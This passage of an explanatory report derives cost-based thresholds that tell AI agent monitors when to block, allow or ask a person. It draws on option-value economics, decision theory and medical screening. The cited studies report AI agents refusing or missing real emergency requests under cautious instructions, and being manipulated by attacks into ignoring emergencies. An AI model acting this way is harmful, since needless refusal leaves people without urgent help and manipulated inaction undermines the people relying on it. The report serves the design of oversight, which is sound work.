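Real losses from security incidents are at least this uneven. Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 2025* (2025) analyzed reported losses from 2015 to 2024 and found a median of $603,000 and a mean of $14 million, 23 times as high. The victim's size explains part of the spread. Carrier Management (2025) reported on a study of 10,402 cyber insurance claims in which large companies made up 2% of the dataset but over half of the costs. A small company that used an industry-wide average for M could therefore be far off. Both sources mostly cover losses big enough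 for someone to report or claim, so they are better evidence of how widely losses vary than of what a typical agent mistake costs.

In some models of these losses, the average is infinite. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) discusses power laws, in which the chance of a loss greater than x falls roughly in proportion to 1/x^α. It cites estimates of α between 0.6 and 0.7 for cyber losses. If α is 0.65, losses above $10 million are about 22% as common as losses above $1 million. Losses ten times as large are therefore only about 4.5 times as rare, so the average grows without limit as larger losses are included. Actual losses are limited by the amount of money in the world, but the average of a company's recorded losses may keep jumping instead of settling.

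*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) proposes that the very largest cyber losses follow this pattern, but notes that a proper test would need many more cases than researchers have.

Using the median instead would be worse, because it ignores disasters. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proposes a better remedy for agents that rely on stored information. The agent may proceed only if the expected loss is low enough and the probability of a large loss is below a fixed limit. An operator could similarly refuse any action with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing over $1 million. Someone would still have to estimate that chance, but not whether the disaster would cost $5 million or $50 million.

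### The cost of a false block

A false block can cost money in four ways:

- **Delay.** The work waits, along with anything that depends on it.
- **Retry.** The agent spends time and computing power on another attempt or another route.
- **Interruption.** Someone has to read the request, decide, and then get back to what they were doing.
- **Abandoned work.** Sometimes the agent or the user gives up, and the task's value is lost.

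Suppose a person paid $60 an hour takes two minutes to deal with a prompt and four more to get back to their own work. That costs $6. The delay adds $1.50 and the retry adds $0.50. If one false block in 50 leads someone to abandon a task worth $100, that adds $2 on average, so B, the cost of a false block, is $10. The chance of abandonment is the hardest of these numbers to guess, so the operator should measure it.

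Interrupting a person should be counted as a separate cost because more computing power can't replace a person's attention. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulates several ways of deciding which actions to check, all with the same computing budget. When the system ranked actions by their chance of failure alone, 14.75% of runs had a harmful side effect. Ranking by that chance multiplied by the cost of failure cut this to 5.82%, but sent 12.6% of actions to a person. The CASEL method, which also counts the cost of interaction, sent 8.7%, with harm in 7.02% of runs. The simulation uses assumed values for all the costs and for how well each kind of check works, so the percentages shouldn't be expected to carry over to a real system.

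B also depends on what happens after a block. *AI Mismatches* (2025) compares two child-welfare tools in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When Hello Baby wrongly flags a family, the family is offered help it doesn't need. Errors by the Allegheny Family Screening Tool are much more severe, and low-income and minority families are overrepresented in the data behind it. With agents, a wrong block does little harm if the monitor only pauses to ask a question, but it does more if the monitor ends the whole run and throws away two hours of good work.

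### Why a block usually keeps options open

An operator can approve a blocked database deletion later but cannot undo one that went through. Economists studying the development of natural land independently worked out the value of this flexibility in two papers, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974). Henry's example was whether to destroy public forest for a ring road around Paris. He showed that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will make irreversible choices too often, even if they are not risk-averse.

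Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a short derivation with two periods. The planner can develop the land now or wait, and learns the true benefits at the start of the second period. The option value is the gain from choosing after learning the facts instead of before:

option value = E[max(keep, develop)] − max(E[keep], E[develop])

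E is the expected value. The option value is never negative, because someone who knows the facts can always make the choice they would have made without them.

Suppose an agent proposes to delete an old archive that someone has a 5% chance of needing. Deleting it saves $1,000 if nobody needs it and causes a net loss of $9,000 if someone does. Deleting it now is therefore worth 0.95 × $1,000 − 0.05 × $9,000, or $500 on average, so a simple calculation favours deletion. But if the operator asks the archive's owner first, it saves $1,000 in 95% of cases and loses nothing in the rest, for an average of $950. The option value of waiting for the owner's answer is the $450 difference, so waiting is better as long as it costs less than that.

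*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) applies the same rule to business investment. A firm should commit only when the cost of delay exceeds the expected value of waiting. As Fisher points out, waiting is valuable only if someone learns something in the meantime. If a blocked request sits in a queue until the owner approves it without looking, the block has cost money for no benefit.

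This argument supports keeping B low for most blocks, but not adding a premium to A, which already includes the full cost of an irreversible mistake. When the monitor wrongly blocks the archive deletion, the company still gets the $1,000 saving, a day later, so B is the cost of that day's delay and of the owner's time.

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognized, but fails when people are very unwilling to give up benefits now for benefits later. Someone who urgently needs an action to run is similarly unwilling to wait.

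### When waiting does the damage

The OECD notes that both a policy's costs and the benefits it gives up can be irreversible, so either choice can cause an irreversible loss. A monitor's block can likewise do harm that later approval can't repair, for example by holding up a court filing past its deadline or delaying an urgent security fix while attackers are breaking in.

Penn Medicine describes a hospital trial its researchers began in 2006, which tested alerts for doctors who ordered the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely. In one group, the computer blocked the order unless the doctor went through a deliberately inconvenient procedure to confirm it. Doctors in that group dropped the order after 57.2% of alerts, compared with 13.5% in the other group. But after six months a review board ended the trial because four patients had received a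 drug late, though none came to harm. Such delays seem to be unusual, since *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies and almost all reported better prescribing.

The same conflict arises during outages. Cai and colleagues tried different settings of the gate that decides which automatic repairs may run. Moving from the most lenient setting to the strictest reduced the harm rate from 12% to under 2%. It also reduced the share of faults that the system fixed within five minutes from 94% to 65%, because more repairs waited for a person while the service stayed broken.

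*SentryBench* (Yusuf, Aditi and Mazed, 2026) tests agents on simulated emergency calls and disaster messages, some containing attacks. The agents can dispatch responders, send public alerts or look up citizens' records. Each scenario has one cost for missing a real emergency and another for taking an unwarranted action, and total harm is the average of the costs the agent incurs. The paper calls a missed emergency a false negative because the agent failed to act. If the emergency was missed because a monitor stopped a dispatch, the error would be a false block.

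They then prove when extra caution makes things worse. Assume that a cautious agent differs from an ordinary one only in resisting more attacks and in refusing some real emergencies that the ordinary agent would have handled. Then:

change in total harm = cost of the emergencies newly refused − harm from attacks averted

Caution raises total harm whenever refusing emergency requests costs more than the prevented attacks would have. For example, if caution prevents $40,000 of attack damage but refuses three emergency requests at a cost of $20,000 each, harm rises by $20,000. The proof is simple arithmetic, so the interesting question is how large the two amounts are in practice.

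Yusuf and colleagues tested three models with no defense, then with an instruction to hold back and pass the matter to a person when in doubt. They also tried a gate that sent important actions to a person only when the incoming text showed signs of manipulation.

| Model | Emergencies missed, no defense | Emergencies missed, cautious | Harm, no defense | Harm, cautious | Harm, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
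| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.5% | 65.0% | 0.85 | 1.33 | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | 62.5% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.60 | 0.60 |

The cautious instruction lowered the success rate of attacks by at most 3.7 percentage points, and it produced the most harm with every model. The percentages for the two larger models appear to rest on only eight or nine emergencies each, and these models are now old. The researchers also set the costs themselves and left calibration by a panel to future work. That probably matters less than it seems to, because the cost assigned to an unwarranted action had little influence on the ranking. No model sent a false alert in response to an ambiguous report, and all seven successful attacks worked by getting the agent to ignore a real emergency.

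Other agents err the opposite way. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) tested 28 voice systems on calls in which something in the audio other than the words warranted a protective step. The systems carried out the routine action anyway in 41% of those calls, and took an unnecessary protective step in 12% of ordinary ones. The study didn't weight these errors by severity, but extra caution would help much more there than in SentryBench.

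An operator should therefore check whether someone can undo a block in time, as it already does for an action. Suppose people answer 2% of blocked dispatches too late, and each late answer causes $1 million of harm. Late answers alone then add $20,000 to B, compared with $10 for the ordinary block above.

### Who bears the cost

The cost of a wrong allow (A) and the cost of a wrong block (B) often fall on different people. A wrong block annoys the user, who complains to the company that runs the agent. A wrong allow may hurt a customer who has never heard of the agent. If a leak costs the company $10,000 and its customers $40,000, and the company counts only its own losses, it will set A at a fifth of the true figure.

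*Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that companies will tend to make this mistake without meaning to. Friction shows up immediately in their product metrics, whereas the harm from an unauthorized action comes later, affects several parties and is hard to trace back to the agent. The paper argues that better measurement alone won't fix this, because delayed and scattered consequences are part of how agents fail. *Options, Quasi Options, and the Opportunity to Develop a Resource* reaches a similar result for land development, where private decision-makers invest more than would be best for society because some of the environmental cost falls on others.

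The bias can also favour blocking actions. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes a hospital rule that made doctors phone the laboratory before repeating a test. The rule's supporters credited it with avoiding $183,586 in costs over two years, but left out the time doctors spent on the phone. Because the laboratory did the accounting and the burden fell on the doctors, the blocks looked less harmful than they were.

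*Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019), which models when an organization should step in to stop a payment, makes a similar omission explicitly. It includes a cost for needless interventions but sets it to zero for a social security office, because claimants can't switch to another provider. That may be right for the office's budget, but it leaves out the harm to a claimant whose rent money arrives late.

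There is no neutral way to decide whose costs count. If the aim is to limit harm overall, A and B should each include everyone's losses. A company may still give its own losses more weight, but it should at least record them separately from other people's so that anyone reviewing the monitor can see that choice.

### Harms that resist a price

Some harms, such as a death or the exposure of someone's medical history, have no convincing price. Even ordinary business losses are hard to measure in full. The Cyentia Institute warns that its figures often leave out indirect and intangible effects and are therefore conservative. An operator who leaves M blank because it can't price a harm is in effect setting the cost of that harm to zero.

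A rough range is often enough. If the production database could be worth anything from $50,000 to $5 million, A is at least 5,000 times the $10 cost of an ordinary false block, so the monitor should be very strict anywhere in that range. The range matters more for the shared configuration. If M could be anything from $2,000 to $200,000, A runs from $380 to about $20,000, and the operator should find out more before choosing a threshold.

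If people object to putting any price on a harm, the operator can limit its probability, as with very large losses, or remove the agent's ability to take the action. Neither is enough for an emergency dispatcher, because lives may also depend on the action going ahead. Someone then has to compare the harms of allowing and blocking the action directly, and the people who would suffer those harms should have a say.

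## Calculating the threshold for each class of action

Once an operator has assigned a loss to a false allow (A) and to a false block (B), they can calculate the block threshold with a few lines of algebra. In Bayesian decision theory, the best choice is the one with the lowest expected loss. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) applies this rule to software that sorts cases into two groups.

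### The basic rule

Suppose the monitor gives an action a probability of harm p. If the action runs, the expected cost is pA, because only a harmful action costs anything. If the monitor blocks it, the expected cost is (1 − p)B, because the block is a mistake only if the action was harmless. Blocking is at least as cheap as allowing when:

pA ≥ (1 − p)B

Adding pB to both sides gives p(A + B) ≥ B, so the monitor should block when:

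p ≥ B / (A + B)

The $10 false block in the earlier example included $6 for a person's time. A monitor that simply blocks the action and tells the agent avoids that expense, though people may abandon the task more often. If the delay and retry still cost $2, and 3% of false blocks lead someone to abandon a task worth $100, B is $5. With the values of A from the earlier table, the thresholds are:

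| Action class | A | Block threshold | Roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version-controlled edit | $15 | 25% | 1 in 4 |
| Shared configuration with a backup | $2,180 | 0.23% | 1 in 440 |
| Confidential data sent outside | $50,000 | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Production data deleted without a backup | $500,000 | 0.001% | 1 in 100,000 |

If the monitor gives an edit a 5% probability of harm, letting it run costs 75 cents on average and blocking it costs $4.75, so the edit should run. A production deletion with the same score should be blocked, because blocking it still costs $4.75 on average, while letting it run costs $25,000.

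The threshold depends only on the ratio of A to B, so if the operator overestimates both by half, the errors cancel out. When A is much larger than B, doubling A roughly halves the threshold.

Elkan warns that people often measure the costs of different outcomes from different starting points. If an operator counts the lost value of a $100 task as a cost of wrongly blocking it, and also credits $100 to letting it run, the $100 is counted twice and B is $100 too high. B should be the cost of blocking a harmless action minus the cost of allowing it, and A should be the cost of allowing a harmful action minus the cost of blocking it.

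A can also vary within a class. In Elkan's example, a bank decides whether to approve card payments. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a genuine one costs $20 in annoyance. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, while approving a genuine one earns 2% of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is at least 15%, a $1,000 payment at 3.8% and a $10,000 payment at 2.1%. The threshold never falls below about 2%, because the 2% the bank gives up by refusing a genuine payment also grows with the amount. An operator whose agent makes payments could use the amount of each payment instead of a class average.

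### Where the base rate enters

The formula for the threshold doesn't contain the base rate, because p should already reflect it. If only one configuration change in 1,000 is harmful, a well-calibrated monitor gives most changes a very low p. An operator who then raised the threshold because harmful changes are rare would count their rarity twice.

The base rate does appear if the monitor reports the strength of the evidence instead of a probability. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common the evidence is among harmful actions as among harmless ones. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, derives the rule in both forms. With b for the base rate, the monitor should block when:

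likelihood ratio ≥ ((1 − b) / b) × (B / A)

The first factor is the odds that an action is harmless before the monitor checks it. The second is the ratio of the two costs. Landy notes that these factors have opposite effects for airport baggage screeners, since the rarity of bombs raises the threshold and the disastrous result of missing one lowers it. For the shared configuration, the two factors nearly cancel. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the odds are 999 to 1 and the cost ratio is 5 / 2,180, so the monitor should block when the likelihood ratio is at least 2.3. Landy also cites evidence that people choose poor thresholds when the target is rare, which is a good reason to calculate the threshold.

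Ling and Sheng (2008) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* that base rates and costs are interchangeable, so doubling the share of harmful cases has the same effect as doubling the cost of missing one. This is only approximately true for the base rate in the formula above, but the difference is negligible when harm is rare.

A monitor's probabilities may assume the wrong base rate, for example because its developers trained it on equal numbers of harmful and harmless actions. Elkan gives a correction, which is simplest in terms of odds:

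corrected odds = reported odds × (actual base-rate odds / training base-rate odds)

If such a monitor gives a score of 50%, the odds are 1 to 1. With an actual base rate of 1 in 1,000, the corrected odds are 1 to 999, or a probability of 0.1%. The shared configuration's threshold of 0.23% corresponds to an uncorrected score of about 70%. The operator can correct the scores or move the threshold, but doing both would again count the base rate twice. The correction assumes that harmful and harmless actions each look the same as they did in training, and that only their proportions differ.

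The next table applies the rule to the first section's monitor, which catches 80% of harmful actions with a false-block rate of 1%. It assumes that the scores for harmful and harmless actions follow normal curves of equal width and that 1 in 1,000 actions in every class is harmful.

| Action class | Block if the likelihood ratio is at least | Catch rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version-controlled edit | 333 | 40% | 0.03% |
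| Shared configuration | 2.3 | 91% | 3.2% |
| Confidential data sent outside | 0.10 | 99% | 20% |
| Production data deleted | 0.010 | 99.9% | 45% |

A likelihood ratio below 1 is evidence that an action is harmless. The monitor should let a production deletion run only if the evidence is at least 100 times as common among harmless deletions as among harmful ones, a ratio of 0.01 or lower. If the evidence is only 50 times as common, the monitor should still block the deletion.

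### When a fixed rule should replace the threshold

The last two thresholds are finer than most monitors can measure. A monitor that reports whole percentages gives the same score to risks of 0.01% and 0.4%. Even a score with decimal places may be coarse in practice. Kang and colleagues found that every cutoff from 0.90 to 0.95 approved the same plans, because the reversibility scores took only four values.

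A monitor could report more decimal places, but the operator would have to check them. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) calculates that an operator needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to certify, with 95% confidence, that a threshold's false-alarm rate is at most 5%. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of 59 cases in a row without a false alarm would be only about 5%.

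The same arithmetic applies to the risk of harm. To be 95% confident that a group of low-scoring actions is below the threshold, an operator would need to see no harm in about 1,300 actions for configuration changes, 30,000 for transfers of confidential data, and 300,000 for production deletions. Few companies will ever make that many deletions, let alone check the outcome of each.

The table above suggests that the monitor could safely let 55% of harmless deletions run, but this depends on how the lowest-scoring harmful deletions are distributed. The normal curve puts only 0.12% of harmful deletions below the cutoff. To confirm that figure, the operator would need to test the monitor on about 2,500 harmful deletions and find that it caught every one.

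A score is only useful if it could change the decision. Suppose the operator finds that even the lowest-scoring transfers of confidential data go wrong once in 5,000, a risk of 0.02%. That is twice the threshold, so the monitor should block every transfer whatever its score. The operator might as well use a fixed rule for the whole class, either always asking a person or never allowing the agent to take the action. If the agent may never delete production data, its account shouldn't have permission to do so.

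Extreme costs justify a fixed rule here, but many irreversible actions aren't that costly. For example, if a wrong refund costs $500 on average, the threshold is about 1%, which a decent monitor can use. At the low-cost end, if no edit in a scratch folder ever reaches a 25% probability of harm, the operator can let all of them run and save the expense of monitoring them.

Another option may be to make the class less dangerous. In the earlier table, a backup that works 99% of the time reduced A for production data from $500,000 to $9,950. This raises the threshold from 0.001% to 0.05%, which is 50 times higher but still very strict.

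### Asking a person

Asking gives the monitor a third choice, whose value depends on how well the person checks. Let q be the cost of asking and h the share of harmful actions that the reviewer catches. Assume for now that the reviewer approves every harmless action. The expected costs are:

- Allow: pA
- Block: (1 − p)B
- Ask: q + p(1 − h)A

The monitor pays q every time it asks, and a harmful action still gets past the reviewer with probability 1 − h. Asking is cheaper than allowing when q + p(1 − h)A < pA, which simplifies to:

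p > q / (hA)

Asking is cheaper than blocking when q + p(1 − h)A < (1 − p)B. Collecting the terms in p gives:

p < (B − q) / (B + (1 − h)A)

Suppose a reviewer on duty takes one minute to answer and earns $60 an hour, so q is $1. For the shared configuration, with A at $2,180 and B at $5, the ranges are:

| Reviewer's catch rate (h) | Allow below | Ask between | Block above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.046% | 0.046% and 80% | 80% |
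| 90% | 0.051% | 0.051% and 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 0.092% | 0.092% and 0.37% | 0.37% |
| 30% | 0.15% | 0.15% and 0.26% | 0.26% |
| 20% | 0.23% | Never | 0.23% |

With a perfect reviewer, the monitor should ask about nearly every suspicious action, blocking outright only when the probability of harm exceeds 80%. If the reviewer misses one harmful action in ten, that threshold drops to 1.8%, because each miss costs $2,180 and a false block costs only $5. Sending the most suspicious actions to a person, as many operators would probably do, makes sense only if a false block is expensive or the reviewer is extremely reliable.

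As h falls, the range closes in on the plain block threshold of 0.23%. Setting the two limits equal shows that asking is worthwhile only if:

h > q/A + q/B

Here the reviewer must catch at least about 20% of harmful actions. If asking cost $4, the minimum would be about 80%. If it cost $6, as in the earlier example where a prompt interrupted someone's work, asking would never be the cheapest choice, because blocking costs at most $5. An operator should measure h at the volume of prompts reviewers will face in practice, since people may check less carefully when they get too many.

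These formulas also help an operator choose between the two fixed rules. Suppose 1 in 1,000 production deletions is harmful and the reviewer catches 90% of those. Asking the reviewer about every deletion costs an average of $51 per deletion, of which $50 comes from harmful deletions the reviewer misses. Blocking every deletion costs an average of $5. Asking would be cheaper only if the reviewer caught more than 99.2% of harmful deletions. But if the business needs these deletions so much that a wrong block costs $1,000, asking is much cheaper.

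Two of the assumptions are optimistic. Reviewers sometimes reject harmless actions, which adds to the cost of asking. They may also be worst at spotting the harmful actions that look most ordinary, so a single value of h can be too high for actions with low scores.

### Earlier rules for when to ask

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, used two thresholds to decide between acting, asking and doing nothing. His system, LookOut, read a user's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule an appointment. It opened the calendar if the probability was above the upper threshold, asked the user if it was between the two, and did nothing if it was below the lower one.

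Horvitz also let costs depend on the situation. An unwanted action is more annoying when the user is concentrating on something else, so LookOut should require a higher probability before acting. For an AI monitor, q may be $1 when a reviewer is free and $6 when they are busy. Horvitz adds that people can set thresholds directly, but their choices imply relative costs. For example, an operator who blocks at 1% is treating a false allow as 99 times as costly as a false block, and should check whether that is reasonable.

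*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) considers a junior AI agent that can hand its task to a more reliable but more expensive senior agent. When the junior agent has no steps left, it should hand over if its chance of being wrong exceeds the senior agent's chance of being wrong plus the cost of a handover divided by the cost of an error. If the senior agent is wrong 5% of the time, a handover costs $1 and an error costs $100, the cutoff is 6%. Earlier in the task, the junior agent should hand over more readily, because this also saves the cost of its remaining steps.

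This 5% error rate sets a minimum that doesn't exist for a reviewer who only approves or rejects, because the senior agent redoes the work and can spoil a task that the junior agent would have got right. A reviewer who can only reject an action can't make a harmless action harmful. An operator should therefore use a different formula if the "reviewer" takes over the work.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested whether language models choose sensible cutoffs by themselves. Eight models predicted human decisions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan, and then decided whether to act on the prediction or pass it to a person. If the person is always right, a model should escalate when its chance of being wrong exceeds the cost of asking divided by the cost of an error. (This is the lower limit for asking, q / (hA), with h equal to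 1.)

The researchers told each model how accurate a prediction was likely to be and found the accuracy at which the model escalated half the time. This was 56% for Qwen3.5-9B, as if an error were only 2.3 times as bad as escalating, and 92% for Llama 4 Maverick, as if an error were about 12 times as bad. Larger models were not consistently more cautious than smaller ones. An operator who replaced one monitor model with another could therefore change the threshold greatly without meaning to.

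Telling the models the penalties for an error and for asking helped some of them. When the penalty for an error was four times the penalty for asking, Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 62% of the time without this information, 64% with it, and 79% with extended reasoning as well. GPT-5-mini improved from 65% to 87% with both changes. After training on worked examples of the calculation, Qwen made only one mistake, in a case where the two penalties were equal. But it chose correctly only about 84% of the time when it wasn't given the accuracy figure and had to make one up. If the monitor can supply a usable probability, ordinary code can do the rest of the calculation perfectly and at almost no cost.

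### Safety Sentry's adjustable threshold

*Safety Sentry*, the monitor that classifies actions as execute, ask or refuse, is a model with 4 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues had agents carry out tasks on nine working business systems, including a password manager, a ticketing system and a store of medical records with invented patients. Two language models labeled each proposed action, and the researchers settled disagreements. They added examples from five public benchmarks, for a total of 9,203 records.

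Raising the monitor's threshold makes it ask more often but doesn't change which actions it refuses. Two error rates measure the effect. The over-ask rate is the share of actions labeled "execute" that the monitor asks about, and the under-ask rate is the share of actions labeled "ask" that it executes.

At a threshold of 0.68, Safety Sentry had an over-ask rate of 5.05% and an under-ask rate of 4.96%, and it refused 92.7% of the actions it should have refused. Claude Opus 4.7, the best-balanced of the general-purpose models, had an over-ask rate of 13.5% and an under-ask rate of 14.8%. DeepSeek-V3 over-asked 3.7% of the time but under-asked 57.8%. Safety Sentry had the advantage of training on thousands of examples labeled by the same rules as the test.

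Chen and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.68 on the test data, which can make error rates look lower than they are. When they chose it on separate data, they got 0.65 and nearly the same error rates. The rates changed more in unfamiliar conditions. At a threshold of 0.68, over-asking rose to 16.5% and under-asking to 7.7% on an email system the monitor had never seen. The under-ask rate ranged from 5.5% to 14.7% depending on which agent produced the actions.

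Chen and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.68 because it minimized the sum of the two error rates. About 38% of the test actions were labeled "execute" and 34% "ask", so adding the rates treats a missed question as only 1.12 times as bad as a needless one. That weighting might suit a ticketing system, but it is far too lenient for most of the classes above.

The researchers repeated the exercise for three systems and got thresholds of 0.78 for the password manager, 0.50 for a database tool and 0.38 for the ticketing system. With these thresholds, the monitor would ask when the probability share on "ask" is above 22%, 50% and 62% respectively. The calculation did not include costs, so the riskiest system got the strictest threshold only because of how the monitor's scores happened to fall on each system. If a leaked password can cost $50,000, asking only above 22% may be much too lenient.

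An operator also can't adjust when Safety Sentry refuses. If the reviewer catches 90% of harmful configuration changes, the monitor should block any change with more than a 1.8% probability of harm. Safety Sentry refuses only when "refuse" is the most probable answer, which would send many of those changes to a reviewer who isn't reliable enough to handle them. The threshold for asking is still useful because one trained model can serve several action classes, but the operator should set it from costs and make the refusal rule adjustable too.

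### Spending a limited number of false blocks

Users may tolerate only so many false blocks, even if the calculated thresholds would produce more. If they will accept 50 a week, the operator has to decide how to divide those 50 among the action classes.

Suppose class i has nᵢ harmless actions and mᵢ harmful ones each week. Its false-block rate Fᵢ and catch rate Hᵢ both depend on where the operator puts its cutoff. The operator wants to minimize the total harm from false allows:

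Σ mᵢAᵢ(1 − Hᵢ)

subject to a limit of K false blocks:

Σ nᵢFᵢ ≤ K

The method of Lagrange multipliers turns the limit into a price. It adds λ for each false block and minimizes the total:

Σ mᵢAᵢ(1 − Hᵢ) + λ(Σ nᵢFᵢ − K)

At the minimum, moving any cutoff very slightly must leave this total unchanged. Lowering the cutoff for class i raises its catch rate by a small amount ΔHᵢ and its false-block rate by ΔFᵢ. The harm it prevents must equal the price of the extra false blocks:

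mᵢAᵢΔHᵢ = λnᵢΔFᵢ

Dividing both sides by AᵢnᵢΔFᵢ gives:

mᵢΔHᵢ / nᵢΔFᵢ = λ / Aᵢ

The left side is the number of harmful actions for each harmless one among the actions right at the cutoff. In other words, it is the odds of harm there. As a probability, the threshold is:

pᵢ = λ / (Aᵢ + λ)

This is the basic rule with λ in place of B. λ is the harm the operator could prevent by allowing one more false block. If λ is higher than B, allowing another false block would prevent more harm than it causes, so the operator should try to get a larger budget. If λ is lower than B, the budget is larger than necessary, and the operator should use the basic rule and leave some of the budget unused.

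The table below compares a single threshold for all actions with the budget rule. It assumes the same monitor as before, a base rate of about 1 in 1,000 in each class, and a budget of 50 false blocks a week.

| Action class | Harmless actions a week | False blocks, one threshold | False blocks, budget rule | Catch rate, one threshold | Catch rate, budget rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version-controlled edit | 9,000 | 45 | 1 | 72% | 32% |
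| Shared configuration | 800 | 4 | 16 | 72% | 87% |
| Confidential data sent outside | 180 | 1 | 25 | 72% | 98% |
| Production data deleted | 20 | 0.1 | 7 | 72% | 99.8% |

With one threshold, 45 of the 50 false blocks go on edits, where a mistake costs only $15, and the expected harm from false allows is about $5,800 a week. The budget rule moves nearly all of the false blocks to the dangerous classes, which cuts the expected harm to about $520. The budget rule catches fewer harmful actions overall, roughly four in ten instead of seven, because it lets most bad edits run. An operator who judged the monitor by its overall catch rate would therefore choose the single threshold, despite its much higher expected harm.

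In this example λ is about $10, twice the $5 cost of a false block, so a larger budget would be worthwhile. At 73 false blocks a week, λ falls to $5, and any further blocks would cost more than the harm they prevent. To find λ, the operator can replay a few weeks of logged actions with λ set to B, then raise λ until the number of false blocks fits the budget.

The budget rule would still set the threshold for production deletions at 0.002%, which is too small a probability for the monitor to estimate reliably. If the operator uses a fixed rule to block every production deletion instead, including the 20 harmless ones, 30 false blocks remain for the other classes. λ rises to about $17, and the expected harm in those classes rises from about $490 to $650 a week. That increase is fairly small, given that the operator no longer has to rely on such a tiny probability.

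### What the budget should count

A limit on false blocks per action can be misleading, because a task usually involves many actions. Gao calculates that if each action has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless task with ten actions has a 40% chance of at least one. To interrupt only 5% of such tasks, the monitor would need a false-block rate of about 0.5% per action.

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sets its budget for whole runs. Its monitor can pass, hold or block an action, and a hold stops the action when the evidence is weaker or has built up over several steps. To set the hold threshold, the researchers record the highest score in each safe run and choose a cutoff that only a small share of those runs exceed. With 99 safe runs and a 5% budget, for example, the cutoff would be the 95th-lowest of these scores. They set the block threshold the same way, but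 with a smaller budget, because a wrong block is more disruptive.

This method needs neither accurate probabilities nor cost estimates. But it treats a run that risks a $15 edit the same as one that risks a $500,000 deletion, unless the operator sets a separate budget for each class. The false-alarm rate may also exceed the budget on new tasks. DreamGuard raised false alarms on 3.7% of safe runs in the benchmark used to set its thresholds, but on 9.8%, 13.6% and 29.4% in three other benchmarks.

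Gao had a similar problem with monitors that read a model's internal activity. Thresholds meant to allow false alarms in 10% of cases produced them in 18.7% to 20.0%. With a 5% limit on false alarms, one monitor caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt, although the area under its ROC curve was 0.92. That area covers every threshold, including many that no operator could use in practice.

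A false-alarm budget chosen by convention may also be too high for the monitor to be worth using. *RESCUE* (2026) examines monitors that raise an alarm when a robot seems to be failing at its task. One caught 88% of failures, but often so late that it would be worth using only at a false-alarm rate of 1.01% or less. Its threshold was selected for a rate of 5%, which would already have been too high, and on new data the rate was 7.25%.

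Gao suggests that an operator could give different groups separate budgets, or limit the false-alarm rate of the worst-affected group. A company might do this if one team handles most of the confidential data and would otherwise receive half of the false blocks. This would raise total harm somewhat, because each team would have its own λ, but the team handling the confidential data might be less likely to switch the monitor off.

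Setting separate thresholds for more groups doesn't always improve results. *Alarm-Based Prescriptive Process Monitoring* (2018), a study of predicting when a business process is heading for a bad outcome, found that one threshold worked better than separate thresholds for cases at different stages. The researchers chose each threshold by searching past data, and dividing the data probably left too few examples for each search. Thresholds calculated from costs are less prone to this problem, but an operator still needs enough data to check the monitor's probabilities in each class. Two classes with similar values of A may as well share a threshold.

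## How medical screening sets its cutoffs

Most operators have too few harmful actions on record to tell whether their thresholds work well. Medical screening also looks for rare targets and has to weigh errors that do unequal harm, but its programs test millions of people and can follow them for years. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced medicine's version of a threshold based on the harm from each kind of error in 1975, in a paper about when to treat a patient who may not have the disease.

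### When to treat and when to test

The model weighs a benefit against a harm, and *The threshold model revisited* derives both from the value of the four possible outcomes. The benefit is how much better off a sick patient is with treatment than without it. The harm is how much worse off a healthy patient is with treatment than without it. If the probability of disease is p, the doctor should treat when:

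p > harm / (harm + benefit)

This is the basic rule from the previous section, with treatment in place of blocking.

The resulting threshold can be very low or very high. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria treatment with chemotherapy. Malaria can kill so quickly that doctors may treat it even when it isn't very likely, while chemotherapy is so toxic that they want to be almost certain of the cancer first. Chemotherapy itself does lasting damage. A monitor's block is usually milder, which is why most of the block thresholds calculated earlier were so low.

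In 1980 Pauker and Kassirer added the option of testing the patient first and treating only if the result is positive. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains how this divides the single threshold into two, with a band between them where the test is worthwhile. Let Se be the test's sensitivity, Sp its specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears) and T the cost or harm of the test itself. Testing is better than doing nothing when:

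Se × p × benefit > (1 − Sp) × (1 − p) × harm + T

Testing is better than treating at once when:

Sp × (1 − p) × harm > (1 − Se) × p × benefit + T

Suppose the benefit of a treatment is nine times its harm, so that without a test, the doctor should treat any patient whose probability of disease is above 10%. Suppose also that a test is available with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. If the test itself does no harm, the doctor should use it when the probability of disease is between 0.6% and 51%. If the test does a tenth as much harm as an unnecessary treatment, that range narrows to 1.8% to 46%.

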